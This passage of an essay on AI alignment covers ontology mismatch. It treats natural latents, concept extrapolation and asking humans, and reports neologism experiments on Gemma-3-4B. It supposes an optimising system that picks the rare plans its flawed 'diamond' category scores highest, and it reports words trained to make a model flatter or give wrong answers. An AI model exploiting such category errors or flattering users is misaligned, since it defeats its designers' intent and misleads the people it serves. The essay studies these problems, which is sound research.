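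Even a small error in the system's category of diamond can be serious if the system searches hard for the best plan. Suppose it can choose from a million plans, and its category matches ours for all but 100 of them. If it chose at random, it would pick one of those 100 only once in 10,000 times. But suppose those 100 plans score highest because they produce huge amounts of a cheap crystal that the system wrongly counts as diamond. A system that always chooses the highest-scoring plan will pick one of them every time.

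### Stating values over natural latents

One proposed remedy is to state goals in categories that any good learner could recover. Diamond, for example, is a strong candidate for a natural latent, because we can identify the material from any small piece of the crystal, and knowing the material tells us most of what the pieces have in common. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a more ambitious plan to find human values in a system's model of the world and build an optimiser to pursue them. It calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safety, but a possible stage in a longer programme.

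But the theorem guarantees only that the system could work out the category with a small average error. Developers would still have to connect the category to the goal, and a system that searches for extreme plans may find the few cases in which its version of the category is badly wrong.

New technology can also stop a category from being a natural latent. Ventilators did this to *death*, because doctors could no longer always infer the state of the brain from the state of the heart. A powerful AI system would probably invent many such technologies, so its own actions could break the categories in its goals.

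Some of the difficulty may come from assuming that a goal must assign values to complete physical descriptions of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls this assumption reductive utility and argues against it. An agent could instead assign a value to a statement such as "there is a diamond in the vault", and keep that value when it learns new physics. It would not have to rewrite its whole goal after every discovery, but it would still have to work out when the statement is true.

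### Extending categories and asking people

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed that systems learn to extend categories to new situations, which he calls concept extrapolation. The system lists several ways to extend a category that fit everything it has learned, then acts cautiously or asks people which one they meant. A 2022 benchmark by Armstrong and colleagues uses pictures of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". The system trains on these pictures with labels that could refer to either the expression or the word. It also gets unlabelled pictures in which the expression and word conflict, and should learn to classify by each feature separately.

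This would help with carbon-14, because an agent that noticed both ways of extending *carbon* could make diamonds from ordinary carbon, which counts as carbon either way. It is less clear how a system could extend a category correctly without asking. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that if the right extension depends on human values, a system trained only on people's answers to objective questions would have no information about those values. A reply in the same discussion is that caution could make up for the missing information, if the category has a true boundary and each improved version of the system stays on the safe side of it. The redefinition of death suggests that some categories have no such boundary until people choose one.

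Asking people is therefore hard to avoid, but Arbital points out that it can fail for the same reason as the original goal. The instruction to ask the programmers relies on the category *programmer*. If the agent defines programmers as made of indivisible atoms, it will find none once it learns that atoms can be divided. This seems easier to prevent than most such failures, because developers can give the system a physical channel for questions and keep answering them. A harder problem is that people can answer well only if they understand the options, and even then they may disagree, as California and New Jersey did about whether Jahi McMath was dead.

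### New shared words

People could also learn some of the system's categories and give them names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need new words, some for human concepts that systems lack and others for systems' concepts that people lack. A word like "good" could hide the difference between a person's idea of a good answer and a model's, so they suggest a separate word for the model's version.

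They doubt that larger models will make this unnecessary by converging on human concepts. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because people don't yet know how to do what those systems can do. That doesn't quite follow, since a system can outperform people by using familiar concepts faster or more accurately. But AlphaZero had some concepts that grandmasters needed to study, and names might have made those easier to discuss.

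Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. For each of seven concepts, such as flattery or single-sentence answers, they added one word to the model's vocabulary. They then trained only the vector for that word, on 2,100 examples of the behaviour it was supposed to produce. On 100 new questions, they measured how far the word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the examples, where 100% is a full match. They also asked the model to describe the new word or give synonyms for it, and tested those in place of the word:

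| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every concept tested except longer answers. The model's descriptions of the words often worked too, although it had seen only examples of each behaviour, not definitions. But a description can produce the right behaviour without giving people an accurate idea of the concept. One description of the word for wrong answers mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, which isn't what people mean by a wrong answer.

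A stranger synonym was "lack", which Gemma gave for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so the two models shared a use of the word that people didn't know about.

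People already had most of these concepts, and Gemma-3-4B is far weaker than the best current models. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, which is closer to a machine's own concept. The experiments show that a new word can reliably change a model's behaviour, but not that the word would keep its meaning if the model's categories changed. To test that, researchers could give a system a goal stated in broad categories, train it until it used finer ones, and then see which things it pursued.
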